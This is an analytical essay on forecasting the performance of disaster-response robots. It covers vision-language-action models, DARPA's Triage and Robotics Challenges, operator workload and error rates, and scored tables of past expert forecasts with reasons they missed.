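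Many developers use vision-language-action models to control robots that handle objects. These are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink", directly into movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often under a person's control. In use, the network produces a short series of movements, receives new images and produces the next series.

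In 2015, robot software typically measured an object's position and then followed a plan written for that task. A vision-language-action model has no fixed plan that assumes a drill bit of a certain length, and it can correct its movements as new images arrive. But engineers can't easily predict what it will do when a scene looks very different from its training data.

In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested such a model, called π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. The company had trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots with arms in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In the new homes, the robots did tasks such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a basket, and the company scored how much of each task they completed.

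The model did better in new places when its training data covered more homes. Trained on about 100 homes, it did almost as well as a version trained in the test rooms, though the robots still made mistakes. The test is 20 months old, and newer models are probably better.

This is good evidence that robots can learn to work in unfamiliar homes, but much weaker evidence about disasters. Most homes have level floors, working lights and similar objects, and a burnt flat may have none of these. If a model needs recordings from about 100 wrecked buildings to do equally well in a new one, developers will struggle to collect them, because robots have worked at few disasters and only looked around at many of those. Mock-ups and simulations could supply more data, but the robot would have to cope with the differences between the copy and the real site.

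### DARPA's Triage Challenge

Robots have the same difficulty recognising people. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, Gaus, an engineer on the university's RoboScout team, says casualties may be half-buried, hidden by plants or missing a limb. He says people are good at recognising such cases, but robots will miss anything that was not in their training data.

RoboScout competed in the DARPA Triage Challenge, which held its three events in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Triage means quickly deciding which casualties need treatment first. Teams sent drones and ground robots to find people and assess their injuries from a distance, so the contest mainly tested perception.

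Results varied widely between runs. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* reports that in 2024 the team PRONTO scored 56 points in one run and none in the other two. In 2025, DARPA made the courses harder by adding darkness, rugged terrain, moving obstacles and conditions that interfered with the sensors. Teams earned points for each part of an injury they identified correctly and lost points for wrong reports, according to DARPA. The table gives the top six teams' scores in the two scenarios, an attack on a C-130 transport plane and a night ambush.

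| Team | C-130 attack | Night ambush |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 |

DART won overall, but its score at night was almost two-thirds lower. UAS-DTU's score more than doubled. These figures show that a team's result in one scenario is a poor guide to its result in another, but they don't measure the effect of darkness, because the scenarios differed in more than the light. A forecaster who had seen only the C-130 scenario would have ranked UAS-DTU last of these six, yet it came within a point of winning at night.

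The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes four separate tests:

- Robots had 15 minutes to find casualties without human control. Early finds earned more points, and false alarms cost points, so a team could not do well by reporting every warm object.
- In five minutes, they made a first assessment of casualties whose positions DARPA had given them.
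- They identified injuries, judged how alert each person was and decided who should leave first.
- In an optional test, they estimated heart and breathing rates from a distance.

In another part of the final, the robots worked with medics. Half of the basic score depended on how quickly and accurately the robots located and classified casualties, and the rest on treatment and evacuation. Teams got 15 extra points if their robots ran autonomously at least 60% of the time.

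*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes one scenario from the competition, in which a tornado had just hit an open-air market. Some of the 54 casualties were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, while others were slumped in cars or walking around asking for help. RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robots.

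DARPA gave the grand prize to the team that saved the most simulated lives when robots and medics worked together. DART came second, although it won three of the four separate perception tests: finding casualties, making the first assessment and identifying injuries. RoboScout won the fourth, measuring heart and breathing rates. DART may have saved fewer lives than the winner because medics also had to receive the information in time and act on it.

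The contest is better evidence about perception in disasters than the 2015 Finals, because its conditions included smoke, extreme lighting and people hidden from view. But DARPA's list of winners gives prizes but not scores, so it does not show how many casualties the robots missed. Volunteers also played some of the casualties, and organisers could not safely bury them under unstable concrete.

### Questions to ask about a demonstration

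After the 2015 Finals, Atkeson and colleagues observed that roboticists had made many videos of robots performing convincingly. But most of the robots did poorly, and often fell, in tests the researchers did not control. A forecaster who has only a video should therefore find out how the developers made it.

Was the place new to the robot and its team? Operators may know the layout of a building that is new to the robot's software, and a team can practise on a copy of a course it has never visited. The Triage Challenge site was partly familiar to competitors. *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Flacks, 2026) records that they had tested robots in the same Texas town in March 2026, where one robot found a volunteer. In Essen the flats were new to the robot, but people first walked through the stable parts of the building and noted hazards such as wire mesh from burnt sofas.

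A test result is more convincing when an outside organiser arranged the test, especially if the team learned the details only at the start. A company filming in its own laboratory can choose the lighting, the floor and an object that its robot grips well. DARPA arranged the 2015 Finals, but it told teams so much about the objects that they could prepare for those specific ones.

One video of a robot succeeding is very little evidence that it is reliable, because a robot that succeeds only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Even ten successes in ten tries leave a lot of doubt, since a robot with a true success rate of 74% would manage that about one time in twenty. The forecaster should ask how many tries the team filmed, how many failed, including runs the team stopped early, and whether anyone changed the robot or the site between tries.

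## Counting the operators: how remote control limits the work

According to The Robot Report, nine people divided the work of controlling the robot that came fourth at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals. One of them wore a virtual-reality headset and steered by gesture. If all nine worked for the whole 34-minute run, it took about five person-hours, not counting practice.

A forecast about a remotely controlled robot is also a forecast about the team that operates it. The cost of using the robot depends on how many people it needs, how long they have to train, how long each action takes and how often they make mistakes.

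### People and training

One person can fly a drone, but Robin Murphy studied the workload after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and concluded that flying safely beside a damaged building takes three: one to fly, one to look and one to act as safety officer. The US Army had thought one person was enough, she recalls in the US National Science Foundation's *Robots to the rescue*. She says three-person teams are now standard practice worldwide.

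Somebody also has to inspect the photographs. After floods in Texas in 2015, Murphy found that one 20-minute flight produced about 800 photographs, each of which took at least a minute to inspect. The flight took an hour of the crew's time, and the photographs required more than 13 hours. A forecaster who counted only the pilot's 20 minutes would underestimate the work by a factor of more than 40. Murphy's students wrote software to pick out the photographs that deserved a closer look. If software could handle 70% of them, inspecting the rest would take four hours. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, so inspection is probably the easiest part of the work to reduce.

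Extra people can also improve the result. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, cites experiments in which two responders sharing a robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone.

Operators need far more training for humanoids than for drones. Atkeson and colleagues write that only people who had practised for months could supervise the robots at the 2015 Finals, and even they made errors. Boston Engineering, which DARPA chose to lead a study of the operators, points out that the likely user at a real disaster knows the job well but has little training with robots. A local expert can make up for this, as at the German chemical plant, but that adds a person to the count.

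### Why a one-minute job takes five minutes

An operator sees the site through the robot's cameras. To look behind an object, the operator has to move a camera or the whole robot, and a two-legged robot may fall whenever it moves.

The operator usually can't feel what the robot touches either. Darvish and colleagues describe "bilateral" systems, which link the person and the robot in both directions. For example, the operator may wear an exoskeleton that pushes back when the robot's arm meets resistance. These systems need a fast connection. If the push arrives half a second late, the contact may already have changed, and the operator's correction can make matters worse.

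Lag slows ordinary steering too. An operator who cannot immediately see the result of a command tends to make a small movement, wait for a new picture and then make another.

Operators also lose time switching between levels of control. At the Finals they wanted to set the speed of a single joint, move a hand in a chosen direction, pick a grasp or a foothold, adjust settings such as speed, or start a whole task. They needed all of these because when an automatic movement almost works, the operator still has to finish it by hand. Switching can also cause errors. Boston Engineering's list of problems at the Finals includes operators who missed a step in changing the robot's state and caused a critical error.

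Suppose a person standing at a valve can close it in one minute, with 20 movements of three seconds each. A remotely controlled robot moves just as fast, but after each movement the operator waits two seconds for the picture and spends ten seconds checking it and choosing the next movement. Closing the valve with the robot therefore takes five minutes.

total time = number of movements × (moving + lag + checking)

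That gives 20 × (3 + 2 + 10) = 300 seconds, or five minutes. If one movement in five fails and the operator has to repeat it, the average rises to 300 ÷ 0.8 = 375 seconds, or just over six minutes.

A perfect link would save only 40 of the original 300 seconds, because checking takes 200. Supervised autonomy saves more by reducing the number of checks. If software groups the 20 movements into four stages of 15 seconds, and the operator spends 20 seconds checking each stage, the job takes 4 × (15 + 2 + 20) = 148 seconds.

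Simple jobs at the Finals took longer than a person would expect. According to Boston Engineering, teams averaged 5 minutes 36 seconds to push down a lever and 11 minutes 25 seconds to move a plug from one socket to another. About 30% of attempts at the plug involved a critical incident other than a fall or a reset, twice the rate for the lever. A dropped plug hung near the robot's knees, and none of the teams that dropped it tried to pick it up again. The example's assumption that operators can simply repeat a failed movement is therefore optimistic.

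A robot's body partly determines how much checking it needs. Operators whose robots walked over the cinder blocks adjusted individual footsteps, and the crossing took 7 minutes 40 seconds on average. Robots on wheels or tracks pushed through the debris in 4 minutes 47 seconds, and their operators mostly just gave directions. Robots that could stand without balancing turned the valve in half the average time, while the others took about a fifth longer than average.

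### What separated the teams in 2015

*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compares the teams' methods of control with their results. Observers watched all 23 teams' robots on the course, and 20 teams also let them into their control rooms. They divided each task into smaller steps and recorded attempts, times and critical incidents.

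According to Boston Engineering's account of the study, there was little connection between how much autonomy a team used and how well it did. Simulating a movement on screen before the robot carried it out was the only interface technique the observers compared that made a statistically significant difference. Highly trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that didn't. But the teams chose their own methods, so the best-prepared ones may simply have been more likely to build a simulator.

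Simulation also helped when the link was poor. The robot could still send its joint angles over the slow link, so the software could draw the robot's current position inside the last good image, beside the virtual valve the operator had placed there. IHMC's operators turned the valve this way with very few new images.

The method fails if the old picture is wrong. Some teams commanded a grasp that looked correct on screen while the real valve was beside the robot's hand. The method also needs a virtual model of each object, which responders in a wrecked building would often lack.

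The study included a rare direct test of forecasts about robots. The researchers used what they had learned at the 2013 Trials to build a model that predicted each team's score at the Finals. Its predictions were within one point for 71% of teams. The teams' own predictions, given in interviews before the event, were that close 45% of the time, and random guesses would have been that close 31% of the time. With about 20 teams, the gap between the model and the teams is roughly five predictions, and Boston Engineering was judging its own work. Still, the result suggests that an outsider who looks at training, interfaces and stability can forecast a robot's performance better than the people who built it.

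Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams at the same event what had gone wrong. All of the top six teams reported major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Time pressure caused problems by making the operators hurry, but the researchers found no sign that robots had fallen because they moved too fast.

No robot at the Finals was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task, so operators contributed to the successes as well as the failures. Atkeson and colleagues had expected the robots to be the main problem, but after the contest they thought it was the operators. They recommended interfaces with fewer options and no typing, ideally with a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. Their evidence comes from the teams' voluntary reports, which probably leave out some errors, but the teams had little reason to invent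 any.

### Human error at real disasters

Murphy's book on 34 disasters gives the best-known figure for operator error in the field. Texas A&M Engineering's *Robin R. Murphy's Disaster Robotics available February 2014* (2014) summarises the book's finding that robots rarely failed, but that human error caused more than half of the failures. In Emergency Management's *How Robots Are Changing Disaster Response and Recovery*, Murphy says that 13 failures ended a mission and that about 51% were due to human error.

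Those two numbers are slightly inconsistent, since seven out of 13 is 54% and six is 46%. Forecasters should be no more precise than "about half". Even if the true count was seven, the sample is so small that the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. The figure also doesn't measure how often missions fail, because one disaster can involve many missions.

Murphy, Manzini and Peres counted missions in a later study, *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, using the logs of drone flights after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. Experienced squads flew 34 missions in four days, and the researchers found 51 human errors.

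| Outcome | Missions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with no recorded human error | 3 | 9% |
| Completed, but human error delayed or degraded the data | 27 | 79% |
| Failed because of human error | 4 | 12% |

The 12% is a better starting point for a forecast than the 91% of missions with at least one error. Most of the errors were minor, such as misnamed files, and none directly caused a drone to fail. But the data managers had to rename the files each evening, which delayed information commanders wanted for planning the next day.

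The researchers counted 13 errors in preparing for flights, three during the flights and 35 in the work afterwards. Two of the three authors were the data managers who received the files, so they were well placed to notice bad file names but not bad flying. The researchers acknowledge that the logs may have missed many errors made during flights.

In three of the failed missions, a software bug tilted the camera after take-off. The drones flew the right route and took pictures at the right intervals, but the pictures were useless for mapping. The pilots could have seen the problem on their screens and flown again with other software. Each failure wasted a day. In the fourth, the squad forgot to start recording and then did not notice that it had no data.

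Lack of training doesn't seem to explain the errors. Every squad had trained or deployed within the previous year, and each mission came with a written reminder of how to label the data. Procedural errors became more frequent over the four days, possibly because the squads were tired.

Murphy also suspected fatigue during the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii. Her team flew one mapping mission three times because the drone had not recorded its images correctly on the first two flights. The next day, another drone would only hover because nobody had reset an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the US mainland. The team had flown at night beside a deafening volcano, often in gas masks, and on 17 and 18 May it worked for more than 24 hours. Murphy attributed both problems mainly to lack of sleep, though she said a software fault could have caused the first.

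She also argues that the designer is often to blame for what looks like a user's mistake. When she reviewed the human errors described in her book, she found interfaces that had not given operators the information they needed to make better decisions. "You can only see what you can see," she told Emergency Management. The tilted cameras at Hurricane Ian fit this only partly. The information was on the screen, but the software could have warned the pilot that the camera was pointing the wrong way. For a forecaster, this means a high error rate may persist with new, well-trained operators until somebody changes the interface.

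### Would more autonomy remove the operator?

Murphy thinks a robot that needed no operator would often still need somebody to watch, because many missions exist to let people see a place in real time. Even when a drone maps an area automatically, a person supervises it and is ready to step in.

This argument is strongest for missions where responders decide what to look at next as they watch. It is weaker for physical work, such as closing a valve, where the view is only a means of getting the task done. It doesn't cover every search either, since one person could supervise a group of searching robots in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge.

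There is also direct evidence for autonomy. Romay describes software that two teams used on different humanoids at the 2015 Finals. It let operators share control with a program that ran the steps of a task, and adjust their share of the work as they went. This made manipulation tasks shorter and more reliable, although the evidence comes from the people who built the software.

Autonomy matters most when the communication link fails. On the second day of the Finals, CHIMP lost contact with its operators while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues think the robot could easily have stopped by itself, or even driven the whole course. Their own team lost its link for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where it had expected full communication and had not programmed the robot to carry on alone.

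The hurricane data are less encouraging. The logs contain 26 errors in automatic missions and 25 in manual ones, although the squads flew slightly more automatic missions. The three missions with tilted cameras were all automatic, and Murphy and colleagues fear that pilots who saw the drone following its route correctly assumed that everything else was working. They suggest that greater autonomy in flight might be less useful than an assistant that helps set up the drone, reminds the pilot of the mission's requirements and troubleshoots problems.

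That assistant would also be a form of automation, so much of the disagreement is about which part of the work to automate. In the arithmetic above, software saves time by reducing the number of checks. If operators stop checking altogether, they may miss a fault that ruins the mission. The finding that autonomy made little difference in 2015 is weak evidence about current robots, because software then depended on people to locate most objects.

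### Remote operators behind current humanoids

Some recent humanoids have depended on remote operators even in homes and at product launches. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely assisted the company's Optimus robots in serving drinks and talking to guests. A year later, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household humanoid priced at $20,000. 1X offered to have an employee control Neo remotely for chores it had not learned, at a time the owner agreed to. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot that month, a person controlled everything she saw it do.

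These examples are more than a year old, and the robots may now do more by themselves, but newer work still uses operators. TEPCO's staff choose and watch each movement of the 22-metre arm at Fukushima. In November 2026 DARPA's Triage Challenge still gave teams a bonus if their robots ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, which suggests that full autonomy was not routine.

Developers now also use recordings of remote control to train the neural networks that they hope will replace the operator. A company can therefore have good reason to send out robots that still need people, since every chore adds to its data. Operators' corrections are especially useful because they come from situations the network could not handle.

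One operator controlling one robot produces at most an hour of recordings per hour of work, and a network trained to copy a slow, cautious operator may also learn to be slow and cautious.

A forecaster can tell whether the method is working by tracking how many minutes of human control a robot needs per hour of work. A robot that needs a person the whole time may keep that person safe, but it saves no labour. If each robot needs help only 5% of the time, one operator could in theory look after 20, but several would sometimes need help at once. Even with ten robots, two or more would need help at once about 9% of the time if their problems were unrelated. At a disaster the problems would often be related, because the same smoke or lost radio link can stop every robot in the building.

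## Scoring the forecasts: how far they missed, and why

People expected too much of robots at Macondo, at Fukushima and in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, but some expected too little. The table scores the main claims. "Too high" means the machines did less than claimed, or did it later.

| Who and when | Claim | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' task force, 2002 | Plants would seldom need robots, and people could go in | Forecast | Radiation turned workers back in 2011 | Too low |
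| WEST, 2003 | ROVs could not be relied on to shut a flowing well | Forecast | ROVs failed to close the preventer | Right |
| BP, 2010 | A dome would capture about 85% of the oil | Forecast | Icy slush blocked the dome | Too high |
| MIT, 2010 | 5,000 Seaswarm robots could clean up the spill in a month | Sales promise | Nobody built them | Probably too high |
| Japanese public, 2011 | Japan would have a robot ready | Public expectation | American robots went in on day 37 | Too high |
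| Government and TEPCO, 2011 | Start emptying the Unit 4 pool by the end of 2013 | Schedule | Started in November 2013 | Right |
| Government and TEPCO, 2011 | Start removing debris by December 2021 | Schedule | A trial began in September 2024 | Too high |
| Government and TEPCO, 2019 | Start removing debris at Unit 2 in 2021 | Schedule | The same trial, with a simpler device than planned | Too high |
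| DARPA, 2012 | Robots would do eight tasks, including a ladder and a pump | Programme goal | DARPA made most of the tasks easier | Too high |
| Pratt, 2012 | Very probably no robot would succeed the first time | Forecast | None did | Right |
| Pratt, 2013 | Maybe no team would score half the points | Forecast | Four teams did | Too low |
| DARPA, 2013 | Robots at the Finals would be about as competent as a two-year-old | Forecast | Operators still did much of the work | Too high |
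| Pratt, 2015 | CHIMP essentially could not fall | Forecast | It fell on the first day | Too high |
| Pratt, 2015 | The robots were very far from ready for real disasters | Forecast | Most of the humanoids fell, and none that walked on two legs got up | Right |
| Holson, 2025 | The hardest of his humanoid tasks would take a year or more | Forecast | Robots did almost all of them in three months | Too low |

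Of the nine forecasts, three were too high, three right and three too low. Of the six other claims, five were too high. These other claims include the worst misses at Fukushima, a schedule and a public expectation, so the record looks much worse if a critic counts every claim as a forecast.

These nine forecasts are too small and selective a sample to give a reliable error rate. The cases are famous partly because things went wrong, and Pratt made four of the nine.

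All three correct forecasts were pessimistic. Excluding the task force's forecast, which was about the need for robots, a forecaster who always predicted failure would have been right in six of the remaining eight cases. That forecaster would have been wrong about the 2013 Trials and Holson's tasks, neither of which took place at a disaster.

### Japan's expert surveys

Most of these forecasts looked only a few years ahead. Japan's national Delphi surveys, run about every five years since 1971, provide a longer test because they ask experts when a technology will arrive. The organisers ask the experts the same questions at least twice, and show them the first results before the second round so they can reconsider.

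*The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), by the government research institute NISTEP, covered 1,072 topics. In 1998 the Japanese fire service ran its own survey on 30 firefighting technologies, approaching 121 specialists and 49 fire departments and receiving 111 usable replies. Kobayashi (2008), an official who had helped run the fire service survey, checked its results ten years later in a series of magazine articles.

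| Survey | Technology | Expected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISTEP, 1997 | Wide use of search-and-rescue robots at fires in Japan | About 2010 to 2015 | Too high, unless drones count |
| NISTEP, 1997 | Robots that recognise, find and rescue disaster victims | About 2015 to 2020 | Too high |
| NISTEP, 1997 | A robot in every home that cleans and does laundry | About 2015 to 2020 | Too high |
| Fire service, 1998 | A remote-controlled robot that does a firefighter's work | 2006 to 2010 | Too high |
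| Fire service, 1998 | A robot that a firefighter rides in and steers | 2006 to 2010 | Too high |
| Fire service, 1998 | An autonomous robot that does a firefighter's work | 2031 or later | Still open |

None of the five robots that the experts expected by 2020 arrived on time. As late as 2024, robots in DARPA's Triage Challenge had to find casualties and assess their injuries, but not carry them to safety.

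The forecast of a ride-in robot came closest to coming true. *Kindai Shobo*, the magazine that ran Kobayashi's series, describes Enryu, a large machine on tracks that cleared wreckage from a collapsed shop after an earthquake in 2007. But the machine in the survey was supposed to move like a person. Kobayashi had tried the robot at an earlier demonstration and found it hard to control.

Fire departments had useful robots by then, but not the kind the experts had in mind. Kobayashi counts 45 robots in March 2008. Twenty-six searched underwater and had about 30 successes a year. Seven, including five on trial, gathered information on land and had nine successes in nine years. There was one rescue robot, with no recorded success.

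The experts were more cautious about autonomy. According to *Kindai Shobo*, the most common answer for the autonomous firefighter among the 27 respondents with at least some specialist knowledge was "2031 or later", which nine chose. Four thought it impossible. The caution has held up so far. The respondents saw that autonomy was hard but underestimated how hard the physical work would be even with a person in control.

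The surveys' overall record looks better, but the test was generous because it counted topics that had come true only partly. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five national surveys passed this test. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, reached about the same figure in 2022 for 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys.

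Yokoo explains that the assessors did not compare predicted and actual years, so a technology that arrived 15 years late still counts as a success. Partial successes also outnumbered full ones. About 20 years after the first survey, 28% of its topics had fully come true. The same institute's 2011 report gives a figure of 10% for the fifth survey, though some of those topics were not yet due.

The claim that forecasts "repeatedly overshot" is therefore true of long-range expert forecasts about complete rescue robots and of the schedule for removing Fukushima's debris, but not of the short-range forecasts in the first table, which missed in both directions.

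### Forecasts that were too low

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. The median answer was about 2028.

In April 2025, the winning robot at Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and a forecast that robots would beat people over five kilometres by 2028 would have looked optimistic. A year later the winner took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, or about 12 minutes for every five kilometres, which is faster than anyone has run a five-kilometre race. The forecast was about a five-kilometre race against people, so this result doesn't strictly fulfil it, but the robots reached the necessary speed about two years early.

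A Delphi survey is especially likely to miss a breakthrough because it publishes the median answer, so a few people who see the breakthrough coming hardly affect the result. In Yokoo's example, the experts in the 1997 survey predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, just after the experts had answered.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the PackBots, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. The rocket flew 46 times in its first eight years and had reached 582 launches after another eight. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of them.

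Progress has been fast in running, rocket launches and Holson's household tasks partly because developers can repeat them often under similar conditions and quickly see what went wrong. A team that wants to practise inside a melted reactor may get one chance in several years.

These successes are therefore weak evidence that disaster robots will soon beat expectations too, but they are a better reason not to assume that every robot skill will arrive late.

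### Did insiders do better than the press?

Insiders were often more cautious than the headlines suggested. A newspaper headline left out the Coast Guard's warning that the Macondo well might not be sealed, and a "fast case" for removing Fukushima's debris was reported as a date of 2020. Pratt told reporters how limited his robots were before the reporters saw them fall.

Writers close to robotics saw the same results from the 2015 Finals but disagreed about whether they had fallen short of expectations. In *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Crowe (2015) titled his first lesson "Our Expectations Were Too High" and included himself among the disappointed. An article on Robohub the same day reported that the robots had driven cars, climbed stairs and used power tools far more successfully than its author had expected.

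But insiders also made some of the worst forecasts. BP's estimate for its dome and DARPA's comparison with a two-year-old came from the organisations that knew the equipment best. At the Finals, a model built by outside observers predicted the teams' scores more accurately than the teams themselves did.

Expertise helped somewhat in the 1998 survey. Kobayashi thought the survey as a whole did not predict dates very well, but that respondents with some specialist knowledge came fairly close to the situation in 2008 across the 30 topics. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, also concluded that the national survey would be more reliable if only experts answered. Even so, the respondents who claimed the most expertise on the remote-controlled robot expected it by 2010.

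In their 2012 study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. More than a third of all predictors put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. NISTEP's respondents gave a similar range for their rescue robots, 13 to 23 years. Forecasters may favor dates about 20 years ahead because such dates seem close enough to be interesting but too distant for anyone to check soon.

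On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In 2026 he judged that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although he thinks many readers had found them very pessimistic. He scores the predictions himself, but readers can check his scores against the original text.

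His scoring also allows for hidden human help. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do. These piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Counting only empty driver's seats would have overestimated the cars' independence.

Brooks now predicts that the dexterity of humanoids in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He argues in an essay that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous despite the huge sums companies are spending. The quick success at Holson's tasks counts somewhat against him, but nobody can score the prediction properly until he says how he would measure "pathetic".

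The robots may also have a poor reputation because people remember failures better than successes. Videos of falling robots drew large audiences in 2015, while few people outside the fire service would have heard of the 30 or so successful underwater searches a year in Japan. However, these examples don't measure what people remember.

### Goals that people took for forecasts

The simplest explanation for the apparent overshooting is that people treated goals as predictions. DARPA's 2012 list is the clearest example, since Pratt said at the time that robots would probably fail at the first attempt.

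National surveys can also mix prediction with advocacy. Cuhls (2016) writes that Japan's are more about shaping the future than predicting it. A respondent who wants the government to fund rescue robots might give an early date to encourage that funding.

The surveys asked when each technology would arrive, and the respondents gave dates. BP also gave a percentage for its dome. Confusion about goals can therefore explain much of the public's disappointment, but not why these forecasts missed.

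### Tests that were easier than the field

CENTAURO, a European research project, built a robot with two arms and four legs that end in wheels. *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow* (Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes the robot's final evaluation at KHG, the German nuclear emergency organisation. The operators worked from a separate room and had not practised the tasks. A neutral referee gave the robot full marks for tasks including climbing stairs, connecting a fire hose, and unlocking and passing through a door.

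The team could try each task up to three times, and only the best run counted. Under that rule, a robot that succeeds in half its runs would pass 87.5% of the time. The team completed most tasks on the first attempt, so the rule probably changed few scores, but a robot in a damaged reactor may not get a second try.

Other conditions probably mattered more. The robot had no protection against radiation, because the team did not want heavy lead or less capable computers to limit its research. It also took almost 88 minutes to cross a field of uneven blocks scattered with wooden bars, on a battery that lasts about two hours. A disaster team would also need battery time for the journey there and back.

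The evaluation was realistic in some ways. A camera lost its connection on the block field, and part of the operator's control suit broke while the robot was closing a valve. The team finished both tasks with other cameras and controls. On another valve, the operators stopped after one full turn because they thought that was enough. The referee had expected them to open and close it completely, and gave them 60%.

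Robin Murphy thinks contests can also test the wrong thing. She told Demaitre (2021), in *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*, that a collapsed building is very different from a mostly intact one like those at Fukushima. In a collapse, a robot may have to crawl through a space one or two feet wide, where it has no room for a laser scanner and can't turn around.

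Easy tests can mislead people who forecast from the results, but such tests cannot explain why NISTEP's experts were too optimistic in 1997, long before CENTAURO or DARPA's contest.

### Skill in parts and skill in the whole job

In a 2017 essay, Brooks argued that people who see a machine perform one task tend to assume it has the wider competence of a person who can do that task. CENTAURO's two autonomous tests show how this assumption can mislead. In one, the robot found an unfamiliar power drill, planned a two-handed grasp and reached the drill without hitting the table. But one hand was slightly out of position, so the robot could not press the trigger.

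In the other test, the robot drove around debris and began to climb stairs, then lost its balance. The planning software was using a model of the robot that left out recent changes, such as the battery. The referee gave each test 75%, which means most of the steps worked, not that the robot would finish the job three times out of four.

*Advanced Robot Technology Project in Japan* (Okada, 1988) describes a Japanese government project, begun in 1983, to build robots for inspection, maintenance and rescue in places too dangerous for people. According to Kobayashi, the project ended in 1990 without reaching its goal, though it produced useful components. The 1998 fire-service survey then used the project's name to describe a remote-controlled robot. Half or more of the specialists expected that robot by 2010, although the project had failed to build one.

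This explanation is easy to apply after the fact, because almost any failed machine has parts that worked. It is more convincing when someone names the difficult step beforehand, as the Hizook reader John Nagle did for DARPA's tasks.

### Too few disasters to support a market

Murphy describes public safety as a low-volume, low-profit and high-risk market with no central buyer. She said in 2021 that a drone with every capability it needed cost $1,000 to $3,000, while a specialised ground robot cost at least $100,000 to $150,000. JST, a Japanese government research funder, reports that no market could form in Japan for robots made only for rescue. University researchers did most of the development, which made it difficult to turn the robots into products.

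Bomb-disposal robots had similar problems until the US Department of Justice certified models and set aside enough money for every squad to buy one within five years. Murphy says companies then became interested in smaller robots and better controls. ROVs and construction machines were also in regular use before they were sent to disasters, and they were among the most useful machines at Macondo and Fukushima. JST recommends that owners of disaster robots also use them in normal times.

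Fukushima since 2011 is the main evidence that having a buyer does not ensure robots will be ready on time. TEPCO has had a permanent need for robots, government support and years to prepare, yet its robotic arm for retrieving debris was almost five years late. Regular use can keep a robot working and its operators in practice, but an unfamiliar reactor is still hard to work in.

Price also affects which machine does the job. Yokoo reports that some technologies in Japan's surveys never arrived because an alternative did the work instead. Drones may have taken the place of ground robots intended mainly for looking around. A forecast about one type of robot can then fail even though responders get the pictures they wanted.

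### Rewards for optimism and the planning fallacy

Researchers and companies may promise too much because they need money. According to Suttles's later account, BP gave the US government a more hopeful view of its dome than its own engineers held. After the 2015 Finals, Pratt expected the contest to bring forward advances that had been 10 to 15 years away. He was judging his own programme generously, and nobody can score his forecast without knowing when those advances would have come otherwise.

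Pratt's example also weakens the argument. He was running an expensive programme and had good reason to praise the robots, but he usually told the public to expect little. Modest expectations can also help someone in his position, because they make a mixed result look like a success.

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take because they imagine the planned steps instead of checking how long similar projects took. Fukushima's debris schedule fits this pattern. The fuel pools suggest a more specific problem, which can be seen in the slip ratio (the time a milestone took divided by the time planned).

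Fuel removal at Unit 3 started after 7.3 years instead of the planned three, a slip ratio of 2.4, but the removal itself took less time than forecast (a ratio below one). The planners underestimated how long it would take to clear and prepare the wrecked building, but not how long the repetitive work that followed would take. General optimism should have affected both estimates, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

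### Which causes the evidence can separate

The evidence can distinguish confusion about goals from bad forecasting, because DARPA published a goal while Pratt made forecasts about the same contest. It can also partly distinguish the lack of a market from technical difficulty, because bomb-disposal robots improved once there was money to buy them. However, this is one example from an expert who wants more public spending on rescue robots. The comparison with ROVs is less convincing, because searching open water is easier than searching rubble.

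Rewards for optimism and the planning fallacy are much harder to tell apart, because both produce dates that are too early. A forecaster would need to compare what people said publicly with what they privately believed at the time. BP's dome comes closest to allowing this comparison, but Suttles described the engineers' doubts only after the dome had failed.

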